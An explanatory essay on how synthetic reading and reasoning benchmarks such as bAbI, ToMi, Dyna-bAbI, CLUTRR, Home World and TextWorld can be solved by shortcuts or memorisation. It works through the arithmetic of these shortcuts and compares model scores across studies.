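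This alone could produce a very high question-only score. Suppose the program draws three of the six things at random and asks about the largest and the smallest of them. Of the 20 possible trios, 16 contain the chocolate or the box of chocolates. A model that had learned only that these two are the smallest could answer those 16 from the question alone. Guessing on the other four would get two right on average, for a score of 18 out of 20, or 90%. The real program may choose its questions differently, so the closeness to 91% could be a coincidence, but a fixed order for just two things is clearly enough to make most of the questions answerable without the story.

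An invented example shows how the last room mentioned in a story can become the usual answer. A generator has two people and six rooms. It writes three moves, picking a person and a room at random for each, and then a question about where one of the people is. The question is always about someone the story has mentioned, because the answer must follow from the text.

| Who moves | Share of stories | Who the question can be about | How often the last room is right |
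|---|---|---|---|
| The same person three times | 1/4 | that person | always |
| Both people | 3/4 | either, at random | 7/12 |

The 7/12 has two sources. Half of these questions are about the person who moved last. In the other half, the other person happens to be in the same room one time in six, which adds 1/12. Over all stories, the rule "answer with the last room" is right in

> 1/4 + 3/4 × 7/12 = 11/16, or 69%

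of cases, against 17% for a blind guess. More people help. With four people, all of them mentioned, the rule would fall to 37.5%. But bAbI asks several questions in the course of one story, and the early ones come when the text has mentioned few people, which may be part of the reason why the story-only model reached 53% on task 1.

Once designers know about the last-room rule, they can discard stories until it works no better than guessing, but noticing the rule is harder. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that data made by a program can go from publication into many later studies without anyone spending much time reading it. They say this about fill-in-the-blank datasets, but bAbI has oddities too. One released story in task 10, on uncertainty, includes the line "Mary is either in the cinema or the cinema".

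### Stories about what people believe

False-belief stories are a second case, and their regularities took longer to find. The stories copy the Sally–Anne experiment of 1985, in which children watch Sally put a marble in her basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to her box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble. Most children under three say the box, where it really is. To answer "basket", a child needs a theory of mind, the ability to recognise that other people's mental states can differ from one's own.

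Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, turned this into bAbI-style text. The world state now has to include what each person believes. Every story starts with Anne and Sally in the kitchen and the milk in the fridge. In a true-belief story, Anne moves the milk to the pantry while Sally is there. In a false-belief story, Sally leaves first. In a second-order false-belief story, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk and goes out, and then Sally returns. The containers are transparent, so Sally sees the milk in the pantry, but Anne doesn't know that she has seen it. Each story type comes with four questions:

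| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The first two questions are controls borrowed from the experiments with children. Nematzadeh and colleagues objected that bAbI counts a single right answer as success, although one right answer does not show that the model has the whole situation right.

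They trained four models that do well on bAbI. One extends the memory network with a separate memory for each character, which holds only the events that the character witnessed. Another is the relation network, which compares every pair of sentences with the question. The table gives the accuracy of the best version of each model. Each story contains one set of events like those above in the easy setting and several in the hard setting. For the noisy columns, they added irrelevant sentences at test time only, with a 10% chance of one before each line of the story.

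| Model | Easy | Easy, noisy | Hard | Hard, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end memory network | 100% | 90.3% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| Memory network with a memory per character | 100% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Recurrent entity network | 100% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% |
| Relation network | 100% | 87.8% | 94.3% | 76.8% |

None of the models reached 95% on every combination in the hard setting, so Nematzadeh and colleagues concluded that all of them fail. They also concluded from the drop in accuracy with noise that no model uses the meaning of the sentences. The evidence doesn't fully support this second conclusion, because the training data contained no noise sentences and most of the models still answered around nine in ten questions correctly in the easy setting.

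The high scores are as open to doubt as the failures, because a rule that looks only at the type of question, and never at who left the room, is right in 10 of the 12 cells in the answer table above, or 83%. The answer to the first question is always the first container, and the answer to the second is always the last. The answer to "Where will Sally look?" is the last container in two of the three story types, and the answer to the question about Anne is the first container in two of the three. The memory network scored 82.4% in the hard setting. It was weakest where this rule fails, with 17.3% on Sally's false belief and 42.9% on what Anne thinks in a true-belief story. The match is rough, because the network also did badly on one cell where the rule works.

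In the easy setting, a model could score 100% without tracking who saw what. In the published examples, a true-belief story has four lines, a false-belief story five and a second-order one seven. A model could tell the three types apart by their length, or by counting how many people leave, and then look up the answer for each type of question. This shortcut needs both the story and the question, so a partial-input baseline would miss it. Nematzadeh and colleagues did consider this kind of problem, and made the containers transparent partly so that a sentence like "Sally looks inside the pantry" would not reveal the story type.

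In one of their experiments, cutting the memory network's memory from 50 sentences to 10 raised its accuracy on the hardest combination from 5.1% to 97.5%. The model did better because most of the story was no longer in its memory, which made the hard setting resemble the easy one.

### ToMi and its repairs

A year later, Le, Boureau and Nickel, in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, argued that models could solve the existing tests without any theory of mind, because of regularities like these. Their replacement, ToMi, keeps the Sally–Anne plot, but its program picks at random which of the two characters enters first and which of them moves the object. If the story has a single exit, the program also puts "Anne moves the milk" and "Sally exits" in random order. A true-belief and a false-belief story can then consist of the same sentences, and only their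 order shows whether Sally saw the move.

A third character may enter and leave, and up to two sentences may describe someone liking or hating an object or container, so the length of the story no longer reveals its type. Random stories would not fall evenly into the three types, so the program tracks every character's beliefs, works out the type of each finished story, and discards the story if that type's quota is full.

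Le, Boureau and Nickel balanced the types in ToMi, but the stories still had gaps. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) points out that they don't always make clear which room a container is in. Human readers fill the gap with common sense, so their answers can differ from ToMi's key depending on which noun the program happened to pick. The paper adds a sentence giving each container's location and corrects the key for some second-order questions. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) also notes that the stories only involve moving objects, leave unclear what each character can see, and lack control conditions. Leaving unclear what characters can see is the most damaging of these faults for a test of false belief, because the right answer depends on it.

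Guessing also scores high on ToMi. *TimeToM* (2024) notes that each question offers two answers, so a guess is right half the time. Scoring whole stories reduces this problem, because a guesser gets all four questions about a story right only once in sixteen tries. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) used both kinds of score on 30 ToMi-style stories. GPT-3.5 answered the plain reading questions well, did worse on what one character believes, and worse again on what one character thinks another believes. A model using a general shortcut through the stories would probably not show that pattern, so the questions seem to have measured something about beliefs, at least for GPT-3.5.

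### Newer generated tests

Later generators remove some of the remaining regularities by changing the questions. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) computes its answers by tracking the state of the world and each character's beliefs, much as bAbI and ToMi do. But its memory questions can ask about any moment, such as where the object was before a certain event, so always answering with the first container no longer works. It also marks a question as interesting only if the answer would change depending on which character it is about. If Sally and Anne both saw the milk move, asking where Sally will look for it doesn't qualify, because a model can answer correctly by reporting where the milk is, without understanding beliefs.

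Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests, while GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of them. They add that this success is brittle, since small changes to a story can undo it, and that models do significantly worse than people when the beliefs emerge during a conversation. Both newer models date from 2024, so how far the brittleness extends to the models of late 2026 is less certain.

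Researchers still use ToMi. *Jev-ToM* (October 2026) combined 11,117 questions from nine existing theory-of-mind benchmarks, including a subset of ToMi. A language model may have seen some of these stories and their answers in its training text, which the networks of 2018 could not have done. This gives the question-only baseline a new use, because a model that answers well without the story may be remembering the item.

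## Do models that solve bAbI cope with new combinations of its parts?

Partial-input baselines can detect a model that ignores the story or the question, but neither they nor bAbI's own test sets can show how a model that uses both would handle problems slightly different from its training problems. bAbI's test questions come from the same distribution as its training questions, so each one has the same form as thousands of training questions. For example, "he" and "she" in the pronoun tasks always refer to someone who is walking somewhere, because those tasks contain no other events. A model that learned only what pronouns mean in sentences about walking would get the same bAbI score as one that learned what they mean in general.

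### Two lessons and one question

A compositional test can tell these apart, because it combines elements that the model saw only separately in training. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, built a new version of the bAbI generator for this purpose. The original has a fixed script for each task, while the new one lets researchers choose the events, wording, question types and story length in a settings file. In the simplest of their tests, a model trains on task 2, which tracks objects, and task 11, which uses pronouns. It then gets stories like this:

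> Mary picked up the apple.  
> Then she went to the garden.  
> Where is the apple?

A reader learns from bAbI's task 2 that a carried object moves with the person carrying it, and from task 11 that a pronoun such as "she" refers to someone already mentioned, such as Mary. A reader who has learned both can answer a question that combines them without learning anything else.

The general definition uses concept sets. The concept set C of a task contains its events (such as dropping something), its wordings (such as pronouns) and its question types. For M training tasks, a compositional test has to satisfy

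> C_test = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ C_M, and C_test ≠ Cᵢ for every i

So the test contains nothing that is absent from training, but no single training task contains everything in the test.

Tamari and colleagues built such tests from two, seven and twelve of the bAbI tasks. The seven are the location tasks (1 to 3), the handover task (5) and the tasks with pronouns and joint subjects (11 to 13). The twelve add yes/no questions, counting, lists, negation and uncertainty. Each test uses up to four kinds of data set:

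| Data set | Contents | Questions in the seven-task version |
|---|---|---|
| concat | the official bAbI training data for all the tasks, joined together | 63,000 |
| inject | the same stories, with extra questions about where people and objects are | 190,158 |
| diverse | new, more varied stories, in which pronouns still appear only with walking | 17,000 |
| mix | new stories in which any of the elements can occur together | 3,000 (test only) |

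The program that generates the diverse and mix sets uses rejection sampling, as ToMi's does to balance its story types. It discards an item if it already has enough questions of that type with that number of supporting facts. Without this step, most questions would need only one or two facts. The seven-task test therefore averages 2.5 supporting facts per question, compared with about 1.7 in the official data, so a fall in accuracy could come from the longer reasoning as well as from the new combinations.

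### Scores on the new combinations

Tamari and colleagues trained each model on the official data and tested it on both the official questions and the new ones. BiDAF, a general reading model, learned only from the bAbI stories. RoBERTa and T5 were pre-trained, meaning they had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text.

| Model | Seven tasks, official test | Two tasks, new combinations | Seven tasks, new combinations | Twelve tasks, new combinations |
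|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent entity network | 96.8% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 32.0% |
| Self-attentive associative memory | 99.4% | 67.6% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| BiDAF | 99.98% | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| RoBERTa | 99.98% | 98.7% | 57.7% | – |
| T5 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 62.7% | 67.4% |

The self-attentive associative memory, then the leading model on bAbI, lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the seven-task test. Both models designed for bAbI also did badly on the simple pairing of pronouns and objects, which BiDAF and the pre-trained models handled well. This counts against the idea that the special designs gave those models a better grasp of the stories.

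BiDAF and RoBERTa answer by copying a word from the story, so they can't answer yes/no or counting questions and have no twelve-task scores. T5 probably did better on twelve tasks than on seven because those questions have few possible answers.

T5's seven-task score is also uncertain. The revised paper, reprinted in *What's my model inside of?*, gives 49.6% instead of 62.7%, which puts T5 behind RoBERTa. The largest version of ALBERT scored highest among the pre-trained models, at 80.0%. All of these scores are far below the near-perfect ones on the official test.

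Handovers caused some of the worst errors. If Jeff hands Daniel the milk, they must be in the same room, so a reader who knows where Jeff is also knows where Daniel is. In the official data for the seven tasks, only task 5 has handovers, and its questions are about who gave what to whom, never where anyone is. RoBERTa got 7% right on test questions with two supporting facts when one was a handover, and 82% right on two-fact questions without a handover.

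This may not be a failure to combine known parts. The training questions never tested where the two people in a handover are, so a model may not have learned to work this out. But handovers account for only 567 of the 3,000 questions. Leaving them out would raise T5's score by eight or nine points in either version of the paper, so most of the fall has other causes.

After further training on examples of the new combinations, 500 for each question type, T5 scored above 90% on both the seven-task and the twelve-task tests. Its earlier failure therefore came from what it had learned from the bAbI training data, not from a limit on what a model of its kind can represent.

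### More questions or more varied stories

Tamari and colleagues then compared two ways of improving the training data. The table shows T5's accuracy on the new combinations, by the number of supporting facts a question needs. The first row uses the original paper's figures.

| Test | Training data | Training questions | One fact | Two facts | Three or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks | official | 63,000 | 86.8% | 72.4% | 53.8% | 62.7% |
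| | with extra questions | 190,158 | 89.8% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 71.6% |
| | varied stories | 17,000 | 100% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Twelve tasks | official | 108,000 | – | – | – | 67.4% |
| | with extra questions | 368,831 | 92.5% | 85.3% | 67.7% | 72.2% |
| | varied stories | 24,772 | 99.0% | 96.3% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

Tripling the number of questions helped much less than varying the stories, although the set with varied stories was less than a tenth of the size. Tamari and colleagues call the gain from extra questions marginal, which fits their first results, but the gain is 22 points when measured against the revised seven-task score of 49.6%.

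Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with variety, because the varied stories resemble the test stories in other ways. Both have about 20 sentences, while the official stories average 13.5, and both come from the same method of evening out the supporting facts. T5 still got wrong almost a fifth of the twelve-task questions with three or more supporting facts.

Its remaining errors suggest that it had not built a consistent picture of each story. Tamari and colleagues took 446 questions of the form "Is Bill in the bathroom?" whose right answer was "yes", and asked each one again as "Where is Bill?" Anyone who can answer the second question can answer the first.

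| | "Where is X?" right | "Where is X?" wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Is X in Y?" right | 209 | 4 |
| "Is X in Y?" wrong | 145 | 88 |

T5 got 79% of the "where" questions right, but only 48% of the yes/no questions about the same facts. In one story, Jeff drops an apple in the bathroom. Later, Bill is "either in the kitchen or the bathroom", and then he picks up the apple, so he must be in the bathroom. T5 answered "bathroom" to the "where" question but "maybe" to the yes/no question. In the official data, "maybe" is a typical answer to questions about a person whose location is given with "either", so T5 was probably repeating that pattern.

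Its correct answer may not have come from reasoning about the apple either. The bathroom is the last place this story mentions in a sentence about Bill, so a model that reports the last such place would also be right.

T5 did worst on questions that require combining two such clues. Suppose John is in the bedroom or the kitchen, Daniel is in the school or the bedroom, and Daniel picks up a football that John has just dropped. They must be in the same place, so both are in the bedroom. T5's accuracy on these questions was close to zero because it always answered "maybe".

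### Does the new test agree with tests on real text?

A harder test isn't necessarily a better one, since a generator can make stories difficult in ways that have no bearing on ordinary reading. Tamari and colleagues checked this with a measure from Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* Concurrence is the degree to which two benchmarks rank the same models in the same way. Liu and colleagues took 20 ways of building a reading model, published between 2016 and 2020, trained and tested each one on both benchmarks, and correlated the two sets of scores. They used two measures. Pearson's r is 1 when the scores on one benchmark rise in a straight line with the scores on the other. Kendall's τ looks only at the order of each pair of models:

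> τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

As a rough guide, Liu and colleagues count a τ above 0.8 as high concurrence, and most pairs of human-written reading benchmarks reach it. Original bAbI had almost no concurrence with SQuAD, the encyclopedia-based reading test, with r ranging from −0.40 to 0.08 across the seven tasks. This is mainly because models tend to score either near 100% or near chance on a bAbI task, which leaves little to rank. The seven-task test of new combinations reached an r of 0.92 and a τ of 0.78 with SQuAD.

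This means that researchers who had used the new test to choose between models would mostly have made the same choices as with SQuAD. But much of the agreement comes from the difference between models with and without pre-training. Tamari and colleagues list scores on the new test for 19 models, which make 171 pairs, and 152 of these pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks. In 90 of those 152, one model is pre-trained and the other isn't, and the pre-trained one always scores higher. Within each group the agreement is weaker, with a τ of 0.64 among the ten pre-trained models and only 0.39 among the nine others. The new test clearly detects the benefit of pre-training, which original bAbI missed, but it is a weaker guide to smaller improvements.

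Concurrence doesn't show that two benchmarks require the same skill, either. Liu and colleagues made a benchmark from passages of 150 random words. Each question was a garbled snippet of the passage with one word blanked out. The benchmark had high concurrence with SQuAD for models without pre-training, although its passages had no meaning to understand. Those models do well on both by finding the part of the passage that best matches the question. A second artificial benchmark, made of strings of facts such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur", had high concurrence with SQuAD for models with and without pre-training.

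Low concurrence with SQuAD is just as hard to interpret, because a single sentence is enough to answer most SQuAD questions, and a good test of combining several facts might well rank models differently. The better evidence for the Dyna-bAbI tests is that they exposed specific failures that the official questions had missed, such as the one with handovers.

### Longer chains of family relations

Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, had already tested new combinations with stories about families. CLUTRR mainly varies the length of the reasoning, so a model trains on short chains of relations and is then tested on longer ones. The program first invents a family tree and picks two relatives. It then chooses a chain of facts that connects them, and the model has to name their relationship. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) gives a simplified example with five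 steps:

| Fact in the story | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Stella is Kenneth's wife. | Stella is Kenneth's wife |
| Gregory is Stella's son. | Gregory is Kenneth's son |
| Jim is Gregory's son. | Jim is Kenneth's grandson |
| Adrian is Jim's brother. | Adrian is Kenneth's grandson |
| Juan is Adrian's brother. | Juan is Kenneth's grandson |

The second line depends on a convention, since in real life Gregory could be Stella's son from an earlier marriage. The last two steps also leave the answer unchanged, so difficulty doesn't always grow in proportion to the length of the chain.

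CLUTRR's wording is more natural than bAbI's. Sinha and colleagues paid people online to write 6,016 short narratives, each based on one to three facts. A program joins these narratives to make longer stories. They kept 20% of the narratives and 10% of the longer combinations of relations out of the training data. The question consists only of the two names, so that it doesn't give anything away. Workers with limited time got 40% to 50% right on chains of more than three steps, while trained annotators with unlimited time solved every example they were given.

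In 2019 Sinha and colleagues trained models on chains of family relations with two and three steps, or two to four, and tested them on chains of up to ten. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as the chains got longer. The best was a graph network, which received the relations as a graph instead of reading the stories. It was almost perfect on unfamiliar three-step combinations, well ahead of every model that read the text. When the researchers used the same narratives in training and testing, the text models nearly caught up, which suggests that unfamiliar wording had held them back more than the reasoning had.

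The graph network's accuracy fell from 100% to 24% when the test stories included extra facts that formed a second route between relatives, a pattern it had never seen in training. Several text models did better with extra facts, even though the facts were unnecessary. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the added sentences revealed people's genders, which help in choosing between "aunt" and "uncle". If so, part of the text models' improvement came from exploiting a regularity in the stories.

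### What newer models have done

Current language models still do worse on CLUTRR as the chains get longer. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) asked models to write out their reasoning step by step. In a second condition, the model only extracted the facts from the story, and a program combined them using a table of family rules.

| Steps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 extracts, program combines |
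|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 86.8% | 89.2% | 92.9% |
| 4–5 | 74.2% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| 6–7 | 64.9% | 68.2% | 71.8% |
| 8–10 | 56.9% | 59.9% | 69.5% |

On the longest chains, GPT-5.4 got about 40% of the answers wrong, and exact rules removed only a quarter of those errors. Most of the rest must come from extracting the facts or from faults in the benchmark. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, found a similar gap. A small trained network that was given the family graphs answered correctly on every story of five to ten steps, while the best published score Mohsenvand found for a model working from the text was 73.2%, by a reasoning model.

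GPT-5 got that score at its medium reasoning setting, and 28.6% at its minimal setting. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) report both results in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, which they later updated with newer models. Combining relations over many steps seems to depend heavily on working through them before answering.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested this more directly by switching reasoning off. The prompt contained a chain of facts about invented names, along with 16 irrelevant chains. The three models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, were right at least 94% of the time on chains of up to three steps. At six steps, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29% and that of the other two fell to chance.

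Some errors on CLUTRR come from faults in the benchmark. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) reports 16 faulty items among 400 from version 1.3. Mohsenvand's network missed only nine stories, all short ones for which CLUTRR's own rules give two different answers. Faults at this rate could lower a model's score by a few points, but they are unlikely to explain the whole drop in scores on longer stories.

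Researchers do not seem to have published results for any current language model on Dyna-bAbI. The T5 model in the 2021 experiments had 220 million parameters, far fewer than today's models, so its scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do. Repeating the experiment would also be difficult. Tamari and colleagues knew exactly which combinations of events and wording were in their models' bAbI training data. A current model's training data probably includes many stories in which someone picks up an object and "she" then carries it elsewhere, so a high score would not show that the model was handling a new combination.

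## What does playing Home World show about understanding text?

Tamari and colleagues' tests showed how far a near-perfect score can fall when the test stories stop resembling the training stories. In Home World, the training and test games took place in the same small house, and Narasimhan and colleagues built an agent that learned to complete every quest there. They concluded that a player needs a good representation of the text to understand its situation and choose sensible commands. Whether the agent's success supports that conclusion depends on how much of the text a player could ignore and still win.

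### The house and its quests

Home World is set in a household much like the one in QRAQ's stories, with a living room, a bedroom, a kitchen and a garden. Each room contains an object that the player can use, such as the apple in the kitchen. At the start of a game, the program puts the player in a random room and picks one of four quests, so there are 16 possible starting states. The player sees a description of the room, averaging about ten words, and a description of the quest. Each room has up to three descriptions, and the program picks one at random on every visit. The game uses 84 different words and allows 40 commands, each consisting of a verb and an object.

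Narasimhan and colleagues kept the planning simple so that the language would be the hard part. They wrote quests that mislead a careless reader, such as "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now". The player should go to the kitchen and eat the apple, but a player that reacts to the word "sleepy" will go to bed.

The agent reads the text with an LSTM, which produces a vector for each word. The average of these vectors represents the player's situation, and a second network uses it to score every verb and every object. The score of a command such as "eat apple" is the average of the scores for "eat" and "apple".

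Both parts learn from the rewards through Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each command in each situation. After a step, training moves the estimate for the chosen command toward

> reward for this step + 0.5 × value of the best command in the next situation

The factor 0.5 makes a later reward worth less than an immediate one. Tran (2023), in *Home World Game RL project*, works out the correct values for a simplified version of the game from an MIT online course, where completing a quest earns 1 and every other step costs 0.01. For a hungry player they are:

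| Where the player is | Best command | Value |
|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | eat apple | 1 |
| One room away | go to the kitchen | −0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.49 |
| Two rooms away | go to the room in between | −0.01 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.235 |

The agent first learns that eating the apple earns a reward, then learns the value of the moves that lead there, working back through the house one room at a time. Nobody tells it what "hungry" means, and it learns to respond to the word only because some commands earn a reward when the word is on the screen.

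Narasimhan and colleagues alternated 50 training games with 50 test games, each up to 20 commands long. In the test games, the agent chose the command it rated highest 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. They compared it with a random player and with two agents that replaced the LSTM with simpler summaries of the text, one using counts of words and the other counts of pairs of neighbouring words. The table also gives results for Fantasy World, a larger game.

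| Player | Home World quests completed | Fantasy World quests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | about 10% | 5% |
| Word counts | 46% | 82% |
| Word-pair counts | 48% | 97% |
| LSTM | 100% | 96% |

The developers of the game software wrote Fantasy World, which has 1,340 different words and up to 100 descriptions of a single room. The quest in this experiment was to cross a broken bridge without falling off. The word-pair agent completed as many quests as the LSTM, although the LSTM took fewer steps and earned more reward. The LSTM's large lead therefore appears only in Home World, where the quests were meant to defeat simple methods.

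### Why counting words fails

The example quest and its reversal, "Not you are hungry now but you are sleepy now", call for different actions. Counting their words and word pairs gives this:

| | "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now" | "Not you are hungry now but you are sleepy now" |
|---|---|---|
| Words that occur once | not, sleepy, but, hungry | not, hungry, but, sleepy |
| Words that occur twice | you, are, now | you, are, now |
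| Pairs that occur once | not you, are sleepy, sleepy now, now but, but you, are hungry, hungry now | not you, are hungry, hungry now, now but, but you, are sleepy, sleepy now |
| Pairs that occur twice | you are | you are |
| Three-word sequences found in only one quest | sleepy now but | hungry now but |

The words and pairs are the same in both columns, so the two simple agents receive identical input for the two quests. They also choose each command from the current text alone, so they cannot try the apple, notice that it didn't help and then go to bed. Their choice can therefore be right for only one of the two quests. If all the quests come in such pairs, these agents can complete about half of them, apart from lucky random commands. They scored 46% and 48%.

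An agent could tell the quests apart just by counting three-word sequences, because only one quest contains "sleepy now but". The LSTM's 100% therefore shows that it is sensitive to word order, which is an advantage over the simple agents but a much weaker ability than understanding a sentence.

The agent may not even have had to learn what "not" means. Denying one of the four needs and asserting another gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible quests, and Home World has exactly 12 quest texts, so probably all of them follow the pattern of the example. In that case "not" always applies to the first need, and an agent can win by ignoring the word and acting on the last need. Testing whether an agent understands negation would require quests like "You are hungry now but you are not sleepy now", where the last need is the wrong one to act on.

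### A table with 144 rows

The game also has few enough texts for an agent to memorise them all. With four rooms, at most three descriptions of each and 12 quests, the player can see no more than

> 4 × 3 × 12 = 144

different inputs. A lookup table with a row for each input and a column for each of the 40 commands would have 5,760 entries. Q-learning could fill in such a table without ever dividing a text into words. The LSTM agent had plenty of practice, too. It reached 100% after about 50 rounds of training, which is up to 50,000 commands, or around 350 for each input.

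Students on the MIT course build this kind of table for the simplified game. They give every text an arbitrary number and train the table with Q-learning. In one student's account, AmirInt's *Reinforcement Liveing*, the table reached an average reward of about 0.5 in four of five settings, when the best possible is 0.554. A linear model using word counts could not learn the correct values. The quests in this version appear to be plain, such as "You are hungry now", but misleading quests would make no difference to a table because it treats every text as a separate entry regardless of its words.

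The LSTM's 100% score doesn't show whether it understood the quests or memorised 144 inputs, because an agent could get that score either way.

### A second house

Better evidence comes from a second house, where Narasimhan and colleagues rearranged the same four rooms and changed the paths between them. They trained two agents there. One started from scratch, while the other started with the LSTM from the first house and an untrained network for scoring commands. The agent with the reused LSTM found the best way to play almost 20 rounds earlier.

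A table linking texts directly to commands would have been little use here, since "go east" now leads somewhere else. The LSTM must have kept something about the texts themselves, most likely which descriptions belong to the same room and which quests express the same need. The word vectors, which started out random, fit this explanation. After training, they formed four groups, one for each room with its objects and quest words, so "hungry" ended up near "kitchen" and "pizza".

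The agent's head start in a new house shows that it learned more than a list of commands, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it memorised the texts. An agent could memorise which of the 16 states each of the 144 inputs describes, and this would give it the same head start in a new house with the same rooms. The experiment didn't test unfamiliar wording, which the researchers could have done by leaving one of the 12 quests out of training. All the words of that quest would have appeared in the other 11, so an agent that had learned how the sentences work should have been able to follow it.

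### Playing with the words removed

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) later tested the assumption behind Home World directly. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, they took an agent that learns from text and removed the meaning from everything it read.

The experiments used 12 adventure games written for human players, including *Zork I*, in which the player explores an underground world in search of treasure. The agent learned by Q-learning, with one network for reading the game's text and another for reading each possible command. At every turn it received a list of the commands that would work, so it only had to choose one.

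In the experiment, a standard function turned each text into a number, which determined a fixed vector of random values. Identical texts always got the same vector, but changing a single word produced an unrelated one. In the living room in *Zork I*, where a person reads about a large rug and might think of moving it, the agent saw a code such as 0x6fc and a list of coded commands, including 0x3a04, which stood for "move rug".

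The table gives each agent's score as a fraction of the game's maximum, averaged over the 12 games. The final score is the average over the last 100 games played in training, and the best score is the highest the agent reached at any time.

| What the agent received | Final score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Name of the location, with the commands as text | 0.12 | 0.35 |
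| Meaningless codes for texts and commands | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Full text, with an extra training exercise | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The agent with codes had a lower final score than the agent with text in only one game, *Zork I*. Its higher average is mostly due to *Pentari*, where it scored 51.9 out of 70 and the text agent scored 26.5. Without that game, their averages would be almost equal. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that codes are better than text, but good evidence that the text agent benefited very little from having text instead of codes.

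### Why memorising is enough

The agents are trained and scored on the same game, which behaves almost the same way each time. An agent that has typed 0x3a04 at 0x6fc and later earned points can learn to do it again without knowing that a rug is involved. The list of working commands keeps the number of choices small enough to remember. The codes also distinguish situations that share a location name, which explains why the agent given only the location did so much worse.

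Codes can even have an advantage over text, because a network that reads text tends to give similar values to similar texts, but one word can change the outcome in an adventure game. Going down into the dark in *Zork I* kills a player without a lantern, while a player carrying one can explore. The two situations may differ by a single item in a long description, but their codes have nothing in common.

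Yao and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the games being so predictable. When they varied the random events from one game to the next, both agents scored about 0.17, so the text agent gained no advantage from reading in that setting either. Memorising was enough to match the text agent, but only at around a fifth of the available points, and no agent in this experiment came close to finishing most of the games.

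Yao and colleagues proposed an extra training task in which the text agent must work out which command the player typed from the descriptions before and after it. The network can do this only if its vectors preserve what the descriptions were about. The agent also earns a bonus for exploring situations where it still guesses the command badly. With this training, its best score in *Zork I* was 87, versus 53 for the ordinary text agent, but its final scores were only slightly better on average.

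The exercise helped more when the agent moved to another game. Yao and colleagues kept the reading networks from *Zork I* fixed and trained the rest of each agent briefly on *Zork III*. The agent with the extra exercise scored about 1 out of 7, the one with codes about 0.3, and the ordinary text agent less than that. So what the ordinary agent had learned about the language of one game hurt it in the sequel. The second Home World house was a much easier test, because it had the same rooms.

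They also recommended training agents on many games and then testing them on games they have never seen, where a memorised list of good moves is no help. They suggested taking away the list of working commands too, so that agents have to come up with their own.

### What the text is still good for

A follow-up a year later, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022), qualifies the result. Gu, Yao and colleagues studied six of the games in which the player must remember things no longer on the screen, such as where the lantern is. When they gave a text agent an additional code summarising its location and the latest description of every place it had visited, the average score rose from 0.28 to 0.36.

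With the text removed and only the code left, the score dropped to 0.21. Using a code for the game's true hidden state, so that the agent always knew exactly which situation it was in, raised the score only to 0.22. Knowing the exact situation is evidently not enough if every situation looks entirely new. Because one code stands for the whole state, opening a window makes a familiar room unrecognisable, and the agent has to learn about it from scratch.

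This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which an agent with nothing but codes did well. According to Gu and colleagues, the difference is that the 2021 agent had separate codes for the game's latest message, the player's possessions and the room, so two situations in the same room still shared part of their input. An agent that reads text can carry over far more than this between similar situations, which matters when there are too many situations to visit them all. Home World has only 144 inputs, too few for this to matter.

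### Generating games that nobody has played

*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that can generate as many new text games as researchers want, based on settings such as the number of rooms, the number of objects and the length of the quest. The program lays out the map by a random walk and distributes objects among the rooms. Like the bAbI simulator, it keeps a complete world state, here a list of facts such as "the apple is in the fridge". Each possible action is a rule that replaces some facts with others. Eating the apple, for example, replaces the fact that the player has it with the fact that it has been eaten.

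The generator can construct a quest backwards from its goal. To eat an apple, the player must be holding it, so the program puts it in the player's hands. To take the apple from a fridge, the player needs the fridge to be open, so the program adds an open fridge and moves the apple into it. Finally, it closes the fridge. The player can win from this starting state with "open fridge", "take apple from fridge" and "eat apple". Because every step reverses a legal action, the game always has a solution.

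Templates turn the game's facts into sentences. One set of templates describes a modern house with objects such as a "chilled sandwich". Another replaces the names with symbols such as "adj6 snack6", so researchers can remove most of the natural language without changing the game.

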